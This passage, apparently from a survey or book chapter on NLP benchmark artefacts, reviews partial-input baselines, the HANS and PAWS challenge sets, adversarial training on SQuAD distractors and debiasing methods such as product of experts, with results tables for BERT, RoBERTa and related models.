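Gururangan and colleagues argued that full-input NLI models also relied heavily on artefacts. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 on the hard part.

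The gap suggests that the artefacts helped. But the model still got nearly three-quarters of the hard examples right. Copying the classifier's choices would have scored zero on them, so the model must have used the premise or subtler clues in the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the problem to training a person on examples that allow cheating. A person who sees only the part with the clues has to use those clues, but one who sees the full examples might learn the task properly.

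To test this, they took examples that were likely to contain give-aways and rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, the original premise put her in a lush green field and the new one put her in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

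In one study, researchers edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been fine-tuned on SNLI and scored 91 per cent on the ordinary test set. On the edited examples, it got between 76 and 90 per cent right for five of the six changes, but only 42 per cent for neutral to entailment. The model clearly used the premise, but not reliably enough to rule out some influence from clues in the hypothesis.

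A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), found that the answer depends on the dataset. It replaced each premise with one from a random example. The new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label was neutral. The study then counted how often a model that had first chosen entailment or contradiction changed its prediction.

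When the premise was made irrelevant, models fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis clues, changed their answers at least 97 per cent of the time. Models fine-tuned on MNLI changed theirs 47 to 82 per cent of the time.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Srikanth and Rudinger's. Their rewritten premises gave clear evidence for a new label. A random premise gives little evidence for any label, so models may rely more on clues in the hypothesis.

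Elazar and colleagues also prompted a version of GPT-3. With no worked examples, it changed its answer on 92.9 per cent of the MNLI items. With three examples of each label, this fell to 62.0 per cent, although its accuracy on ordinary items improved. A few examples in a prompt may therefore be enough to encourage a shortcut. They also raise the possibility that GPT-3 had memorised some of the original items.

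Partial-input scores are even harder to interpret for current models, because they can sometimes work out what is missing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the test to prompting by showing models only the answer choices of multiple-choice questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) ran the same test on twelve models, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on a set of school science questions.

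They then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Sometimes a model used a shallow cue. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model correctly chose the car engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was about exothermic reactions, which release heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the answer wrong.

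In other cases, a model guessed the missing question and answered it. The guessed question matched the real one 83 per cent of the time when the answer was correct and 9 per cent when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. But unlike spotting the word "nobody", reconstructing a science question from its answer choices requires some knowledge of science.

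*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this distinction to check multiple-choice tests. The tool reports a shortcut only if models choose the right answer without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was.

### Why a low score does not prove a dataset clean

A partial-input test can also miss clues. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. If the premise contained A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. They used other combinations in the same way, so that each code word appeared with all three labels. A model that saw only one sentence could therefore learn nothing from the code, while a model that saw both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

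They found a natural version of this problem in the original dataset, SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6 per cent, which means the model solved about 15 per cent of the examples it had previously got wrong.

In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", the extra noun was "camera", and the correct label was contradiction. A person can't tell from the word "camera" whether a boy is crying, but similar training examples described children smiling at cameras. The clue came from the combination of "camera" and "crying", so a test using only the hypothesis had missed it.

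A low score can also mean that the model was too weak to find the clues. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the warrant task, reported that a simple language model performed close to chance on the test set and that neural networks did no better in one experiment. It concluded that models could not solve the task by looking at words and phrases. But BERT later scored 71 per cent using the warrants alone.

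SQuAD's low scores had a different cause. The matching shortcut that Jia and Liang exploited requires both the question and the passage, so Kaushik and Lipton's test, which always removed one of them, could not have detected it. Similarly, an NLI model might choose entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and a hypothesis-only test could not detect this.

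## Did inference models mistake shared words for entailment?

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models relied on shared words. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. A model that relies on shared words will answer "entailment" every time and get half of the pairs wrong.

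### Three versions of the shortcut

HANS covers three related heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, in any order. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

The subsequence heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced" but doesn't entail it, because the subject of "danced" is "the doctor".

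The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. For example, "the artist slept" is a complete clause in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", but the sentence doesn't entail that the artist slept. In the sentence about the dancing doctor, "the actor danced" is not a clause, because "the actor" belongs with "near".

The heuristics are nested because a complete clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. A model that had learned only lexical overlap would therefore fail on all three of these examples.

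### What the training data rewarded

Training on MNLI favors the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89 per cent of the time when it applies. The narrower subsequence and constituent heuristics are each right about 95 per cent of the time when they apply, with counts of 1,274 to 72 and 1,004 to 58 respectively.

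The imbalance probably comes from how people wrote the dataset. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that crowdworkers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed sentence. For example, MNLI pairs the premise "Finally she turned back to him" with the entailed hypothesis "She turned to him". It takes more thought to write a sentence that uses only the premise's words but doesn't follow from it.

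A model could account for 133 of the 261 contradicting examples by keeping the overlap rule and adding an exception for negation. In these examples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". That leaves 128 examples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". With the exception added, the rule is right 94 per cent of the time (2,158 / 2,286), and the 128 examples that still contradict it make up about one in every 3,000 of the 392,702 training examples.

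Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 contradicting examples in MNLI, which is still fewer than one in 500. Their count is higher than the previous one, perhaps because they matched words differently.

But the strict rule applies to only 2,419 examples, or 0.6 per cent of the training data, so a model would gain little by learning it alone. Models more likely learn a looser tendency to favour entailment as the proportion of shared words rises, and HANS tests the extreme case.

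### Building the test

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. For each of three heuristics, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, for a total of 30 subcases. They filled each template with different words to produce 1,000 examples, or 30,000 in all. One template for the subsequence heuristic uses the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and takes the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. For example, it pairs the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

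No example written for a broad heuristic also fits a narrower one, which keeps the three heuristics separate. In the lexical overlap pairs, for instance, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words.

Templates also let McCoy and colleagues control the vocabulary. They chose words such as "doctors", "lawyers" and "visited", so that a sentence still makes sense when its subject and object are swapped and general knowledge about who does what doesn't help the model. If the premise were "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read.

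Another control concerned verbs that take different kinds of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but testing a model on this pair would be unfair if its training data contained "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man". The researchers therefore used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training data.

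MNLI's three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. HANS merges the last two into non-entailment because they are hard to separate in its examples. For instance, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" as "non-entailment".

### How four models did

The researchers trained four models on MNLI and then tested them. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN builds phrases by following a diagram of the sentence's grammar that the researchers supply. BERT was the only one of the four with pretraining.

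| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS pairs where the heuristic is right (overlap / subsequence / constituent) | HANS pairs where it is wrong (overlap / subsequence / constituent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every HANS column, and a model that merely failed to interpret the sentences should score near that. These models were almost always right when the heuristic gave the correct answer and almost always wrong when it didn't, as a model following the heuristic would be.

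HANS contains no pairs with low overlap for comparison, so the pattern could also have another explanation. A model that answered "entailment" whenever it saw no obvious sign of a contradiction would produce similar scores. In a 2018 study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Naik and others added "and true is true" to ordinary MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct label. They too found evidence that models relied on shared words.

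BERT failed more often on some types of sentence pair than on others. It got 39 per cent of the conjunction pairs right. In one such pair, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

BERT was equally inconsistent with "if". The sentence "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't imply either that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT rejected the claim about the clause after "if" about half the time, but never the claim about the other clause. It may have learned to reject claims that repeat the words directly after "if" without learning how "if" affects the whole sentence.

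### People made a different kind of mistake

HANS sentences are often awkward, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether people could do the task. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97 per cent.

The crowdworker figure covers 95 people, after the researchers excluded another 105 for failing at least one of ten very easy control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. Crowdworkers in an earlier study had scored 92 per cent on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its constructions are known to mislead readers. In a 2001 psychology experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

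People scored 75 per cent on the entailed pairs and 77 per cent on the others, while BERT averaged about 97 and 12 per cent. If shared words had caused most of the human errors, people would also have done well on the entailed pairs and badly on the others. Their scores are more consistent with readers sometimes misreading a sentence or losing concentration, which can produce errors in either direction. The averages could still hide particular constructions, like the one about the violin, that push people toward the same wrong answer.

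### The model or the data?

DA's design alone explains some of its failures. It has no information about word order, so no amount of training data could enable it to distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". The other three models can represent word order, so it remains unclear why they made so little use of it.

SPINN's results suggest that model design also matters for the subsequence and constituent heuristics. SPINN, which is built around grammatical structure, did better than ESIM on those pairs after training on the same data. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN could use more of it. The advantage was small, however, and SPINN did slightly worse on pairs where the heuristics gave the right answer. Part of its gain may have come from answering "entailment" less often.

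BERT's results are the best evidence that the training data were also to blame. Earlier work had shown that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell a subject from an object. Yet it scored 0 per cent on examples that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that a short round of fine-tuning had destroyed this ability. MNLI contained too few examples in which telling subject from object affected the answer.

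Min and colleagues' Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT has the grammatical information but hasn't learned that the task requires it. The alternative, the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, is that BERT lacks the information. Their retraining experiment supported a mixture of the two, since adding about 400 examples of swapped subjects and objects also improved BERT's answers on several other constructions but hardly helped with passives.

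Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that shared the most words, and retrained several models. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, until most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Accuracy on HANS therefore depended mostly on the rare counterexamples, and pretraining had made the models better at learning from them. Without pretraining, BERT scored 49.9 per cent on HANS even with all of the counterexamples in its training data.

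In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tracked how the heuristic emerged with fine-tuning. They first gave the large version of RoBERTa the task as a fill-in-the-blank prompt, without fine-tuning. It scored 62.6 per cent on HANS, but only 51.1 per cent on MNLI. They then fine-tuned it on increasing numbers of MNLI examples. With 512 examples of each label, its MNLI score rose to 84.3 per cent and its HANS score fell to 54.8 per cent. On the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, its accuracy dropped below 10 per cent.

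RoBERTa thus got better at the benchmark but relied more on the shortcut during the same training. The size of the sample may explain why, since at the rates in the full dataset, 1,536 MNLI examples would include only about one to three that contradict the overlap rule.

A model that sees all of MNLI can do much better. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on the full set and tested them on HANS's lexical overlap pairs. After one pass through the data, the smaller version of BERT got 3.6 per cent of the pairs right where the heuristic gave the wrong answer. The large version of RoBERTa got 92.4 per cent of them right after six passes. Both learned the task from the same examples, so MNLI can't fully explain BERT's failure.

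Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training both reduce reliance on word overlap. They measure this reliance as the gap between a model's accuracy where the heuristic is right and its accuracy where it is wrong. For the smaller BERT, training for six passes instead of one cut the gap from 93.7 points to 18.5. Its accuracy rose from 3.6 to 43.5 per cent where the heuristic was wrong, but fell from 97.3 to 62.0 per cent where it was right, so the average of the two only went from about 50 to about 53. The model had stopped assuming entailment without getting much better at recognising it. RoBERTa's large version averaged 96 per cent.

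Ordinary test scores showed little of this. The smaller BERT's accuracy on MNLI's development set rose by only 0.7 points between the first and sixth passes. Tu and colleagues also found that when they trained BERT for longer, its MNLI score levelled off after about three passes, while its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the MNLI score levelled off would have produced a model that relied more on the shortcut than one trained for longer.

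### A hundred copies of BERT

The score of 0 per cent on swapped subjects and objects came from one fine-tuned copy of BERT, and other copies might have done better. McCoy, Min and Linzen investigated this with the 100 copies that all scored about 84 per cent on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

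On ordinary MNLI examples, any two copies gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time, on average. Of the 9,815 development examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. In some of the examples that every copy got wrong, the premise and hypothesis shared many words. In one such premise, a man leaves a mare called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis says he borrowed Whitebelly, and no copy recognised the contradiction.

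On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28. These pairs come in five types:

| Type of pair | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
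| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The original HANS result for BERT, 16 per cent on these pairs, was therefore on the low side. A different random seed could have produced a model that looked much more capable. But the best copy overall scored only a little above chance, and none got more than 4 per cent of the passives right. The copies were also consistently poor on the other two heuristics, with highest scores of 14 per cent on subsequence pairs and 24 per cent on constituent pairs.

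McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that MNLI allows many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that chance determines which one a training run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found support for this by examining the same 100 copies. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights. They took the weights of two copies, w₁ and w₂, and formed blends of them:

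w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1

If two copies have found essentially the same solution, blends of them should make about as few errors on MNLI as the originals. This held for pairs that had both done well or both done badly on the overlap examples. When the researchers blended a good copy with a bad one, the error on MNLI rose sharply in between, so the copies had settled into two separate groups of solutions.

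The smaller group behaved as if sentences were unordered sets of words. The larger group was sensitive to grammatical structure but tended to do worse on the pairs designed to detect the constituent heuristic. Some copies that did well on the overlap pairs had therefore learned a more sophisticated shortcut.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the two groups still processed the input in similar ways in their early layers and differed mainly in the later ones. This fits the idea that BERT has useful information about grammar and that fine-tuning determines whether the model uses it.

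Longer training may not fix every copy. Juneja and colleagues tracked a similar set of models during training on a paraphrase task. Models near the boundary between groups sometimes moved to the better group, but those well inside the worse group became more firmly established there.

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if researchers repeated the pretraining as well. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work that found substantial differences between models of the same design on HANS and similar tests. They released 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT so that others could check whether a finding applies to BERT in general or only to the copy that Google published.

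### PAWS: the same trap for paraphrases

Shared words can also mislead a model that has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use identical words but describe trips in opposite directions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a challenge set of such pairs, called *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling).

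The usual training data for this task was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. Only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. As with MNLI, a model that relies on shared words will seldom be wrong on this data.

HANS uses a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. Zhang and colleagues wanted more natural sentences, so they started with real ones from Quora and Wikipedia. Their program labels each word or phrase by type, such as adjective, place or person. It then rebuilds the sentence from left to right, filling each position with a word or phrase of the right type from the original. A language model scores how natural each result sounds, and the program keeps the best new sentence if it is not much less probable than the original.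 For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"

About 97 per cent of the source sentences didn't yield an acceptable swap. People then corrected or rejected the remaining new sentences, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed. One pair that failed this test was the question "Why is 20th-century music so different from 21st-century music?" and the same question with the centuries reversed. Three raters thought the meaning had changed and two thought it hadn't.

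Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so a test made only of swaps would reward a model for rejecting every pair with high overlap. To get more paraphrases, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changed the word order but kept the meaning. They also paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the same original, because a swapped sentence that differs in meaning from the original also differs from a faithful back-translation. The finished dataset has 108,463 pairs.

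After training on QQP, BERT scored 90.5 per cent on ordinary QQP pairs and 33.5 per cent on the PAWS pairs from Quora. About 31 per cent of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85 per cent.

Larger models made much less progress on PAWS than on HANS. In experiments by Bandel and colleagues, the large version of RoBERTa got 92.4 per cent of the difficult HANS pairs right but, after six passes through QQP, recognised only 23.9 per cent of the non-paraphrases in PAWS. The large version of ELECTRA, the best model they tried, recognised 42.0 per cent.

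Tu and colleagues suggest two reasons. PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and accuracy fell as length increased. They also found only 247 pairs in QQP's training data that contradict the overlap rule, which may be too few for such varied sentences. A model might learn from a handful of examples that swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" matters, but it may need many more to distinguish "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" from the same question with "rich" and "poor" exchanged.

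## Did training against the traps remove the weakness?

If models fail on distractors and reordered words because their training data contain few such examples, adding more might help. Jia and Liang tried this in 2017 by retraining BiDAF from scratch on both original and altered SQuAD paragraphs. They used the raw distractor sentences that AddSent's program produced, because having crowdworkers correct one for every training example would have cost too much.

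The retrained model's F1 score on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 for a model trained only on the original data. It lost less than a point on ordinary SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang then built a variant, AddSentMod, which put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored only 39.2 on this version, and the original model scored 34.3.

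The extra training mostly taught BiDAF new shortcuts. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules worked well on the altered training paragraphs, where the last sentence was always a distractor.

### Varying the distractors

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so it can't show which mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated them in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They used a stronger successor to BiDAF and added distractor examples until these made up 20 per cent of its training data.

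They also wrote a new program, AddSentDiverse, to produce more varied training examples. It inserts the distractor at a random point in the paragraph and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. Neither the position nor the fake answer then gives the distractor away. These are the F1 scores:

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at the end (AddSent) | At the start | At a random point | At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
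|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse examples | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent examples by nearly 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. Position was therefore the more important cue. A model trained with the distractor always at the start had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8 when the distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last.

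AddSentDiverse removed most of this dependence, but the model still scored about 6 points lower with a distractor than without one. Wang and Bansal suspected that AddSent's use of opposites partly caused this gap, since standard word representations don't identify opposites. They therefore gave each word in the question and passage two markers, showing whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of it. With AddSentDiverse training, the markers raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9. Without that training, the score with markers was still only 44.6, up from 42.5, probably because ordinary SQuAD questions seldom require a model to recognize opposites.

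This was a much better result than Jia and Liang's. However, all the tests used AddSent's method of turning a question into a distractor, and they varied only the two features that the training had varied. They show that the model no longer depended on position or a fixed list of names, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle other kinds of distractors.

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tested a later model for the same position shortcut. They trained a small version of ELECTRA on SQuAD, then fine-tuned it on 700 random examples from the public AddOneSent set. Its F1 score on that set rose from 71.0 to 81.3. When they shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, the same training raised the score only from 69.1 to 73.9, so about half of the improvement depended on sentence order.

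They did better by choosing the 500 examples on which the model's F1 score had varied most during training, which raised the scores to 83.4 on the published set and 76.0 on the shuffled one. On TriviaQA, a separate collection of trivia questions, the score fell from 49.8 to 46.9, so the training had not improved the model's question answering in general. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have tested on all 1,787 examples, including those they had used for fine-tuning.

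### Retraining on HANS

McCoy and colleagues tried the same remedy for inference. They generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's 30 templates, without repeating any HANS pair, and added them to MNLI's training data. BERT and ESIM then got essentially all of HANS right, but DA, which can't represent word order, got only 26 per cent of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

The extra data made up about 7 per cent of the new training set. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, but DA's fell from 72.4 to 66.0 per cent and SPINN's from 67.0 to 63.9.

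A model could get a perfect score on HANS by learning which label goes with each template. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six templates out of the added data and tested the retrained models on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results, in per cent. The "Before" results are for BERT trained on MNLI alone.

| Type of pair left out | Premise and hypothesis | Follows? | Before | After |
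|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | No | 8 | 84 |
| Adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. / The lawyers advised the manager. | Yes | 100 | 96 |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | No | 25 | 97 |
| Preposition | The tourists by the actor called the authors. / The tourists called the authors. | Yes | 100 | 100 |
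| Swapped subject and object | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause | The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. / The judges saw the athlete. | Yes | 98 | 20 |
| Subordinate clause | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | No | 50 | 100 |
| Subordinate clause | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Yes | 100 | 3 |
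| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | No | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100 | 0 |

The adverb and preposition results are good evidence of transfer. BERT had not trained on either kind of adverb pair in the added data, yet it could now usually tell "probably" from "certainly".

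In the same experiment that gave BERT a perfect score on swapped subjects and objects, it wrongly rejected 80 per cent of the relative-clause pairs, almost all of which it had got right before. It also rejected nearly every subordinate-clause pair, whether the sentence began with "unless" or "because". Some of its apparent progress may therefore have come from a new tendency to reject unfamiliar pairs with high overlap.

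The results for passives show how the new training could create another shortcut. When the researchers left the entailed passives out of the training data but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". In a separate experiment, they left out the non-entailed passives instead, and BERT got none of those right, as if it had learned the reverse rule.

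McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a set of comparative sentences that other researchers published in 2018. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Training on all the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 per cent, without any loss on the entailed ones. On long non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose only from 26 to 33 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the short pairs benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

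### Training around a shortcut

Adding counterexamples requires someone to write or generate them. Another approach keeps the original training data but reduces how much a model gains from learning the shortcut. One such method, product of experts, combines the predictions of two models during training.

Researchers first train a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For NLI, they might give it a few measures of word overlap instead of the sentences. They then freeze the weak model and train the main model so that the two models' combined prediction is correct. After training, they use only the main model.

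*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives the formula for combining them. If p is the main model's list of label probabilities and b is the weak model's, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This means multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two labels, and the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever the premise contains all of the hypothesis's words. The main model starts undecided, at 0.5 for each label. The combined probability of entailment is

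(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Under the usual training rule, the push on the main model's score for the correct label is proportional to 1 minus the probability of that label. If entailment has a probability of 0.9, its score gets a push of 0.1 upward when it is correct and 0.9 downward when it is wrong. If the shortcut is right nine times in ten, the nine small upward pushes cancel the one large downward push. Training therefore doesn't teach the main model that overlap means entailment, because the weak model already supplies that information.

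In ordinary training, each example would push the model by 0.5. With nine examples pushing toward the shortcut and one pushing away, the net push would be 4 toward it.

The paper also gives a probabilistic justification. Divide an example x into its shortcut features, xᵇ, and everything else, x⁻ᵇ. If the two are independent once the label c is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x⁻ᵇ) × p(c | xᵇ) / p(c)

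The weak model estimates the part that depends on the shortcut, which encourages the main model to estimate the part that doesn't. The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for language, because the words two sentences share also contribute to their meaning. The method also only makes using overlap less rewarding for the main model and doesn't prevent it.

This version requires researchers to know the shortcut in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by training a weak model in the ordinary way and letting it pick up whatever shortcuts it finds. The main model then learns less from the examples the weak model gets right. One drawback is that the weak model can get some of those examples right for good reasons.

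*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of this kind. Plain BERT scored 84.4 per cent on MNLI and 62.9 per cent on HANS. A product-of-experts method from an earlier group scored 84.0 and 66.5 per cent, a modest gain on HANS with a small loss on MNLI.

Their own method also needs no knowledge of the shortcut. They trained a simple model that ignores word order and recorded the 63,390 MNLI examples that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. In these examples, entailed pairs share slightly fewer words than other pairs, unlike in MNLI as a whole. They then fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, and again on just these examples. The second round raised its HANS score to 70.5 but lowered its MNLI score to 83.1. A second round on the same number of random examples brought the HANS score to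 only 63.6, so the choice of examples mattered.

A similar procedure raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS, the paraphrase test with rearranged words, from 34.5 to 48.8 per cent, but BERT still got about half the pairs wrong.

### UNMASK

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for shortcuts. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read unlabelled MNLI examples and propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. Statistical tests and other filters reduced the 625 proposals to ten patterns that helped predict a label.

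GPT-4o edited examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label, and the change in a trained model's prediction showed whether the model used that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis, although that pattern had the strongest statistical link to a label.

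Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as input for the weak model in a product of experts. These are the average results for the base version of BERT over three training runs, in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| HANS overall | 52.4 | 63.8 |
| Non-entailed overlap pairs | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| Non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1.4 | 15.3 |
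| Non-entailed constituent pairs | 5.3 | 29.0 |

The gain on overlap pairs was large, but the method was unreliable, as the three runs scored 37, 51 and 75 per cent. Accuracy on the other two kinds of pair remained very low. Judging from the overall scores, BERT got about 95 per cent of the entailed pairs right, down from about 99.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from identifying overlap in particular. When the weak model's features were a list of single words, which can't measure how much two sentences overlap, BERT still got 40 per cent of the non-entailed overlap pairs right in one run. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a more general change in how readily BERT answers "entailment".

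A better pretrained model improved accuracy more than debiasing did. RoBERTa, with ordinary training, got 80.5 per cent of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and debiasing with product of experts raised this to 88.4 per cent. The debiased model still got only 36.4 per cent of the subsequence pairs right.

### Writing new examples to fool a model

The methods so far start from a known dataset or trap. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid people to find whatever would fool a current model. The resulting dataset is usually called ANLI.

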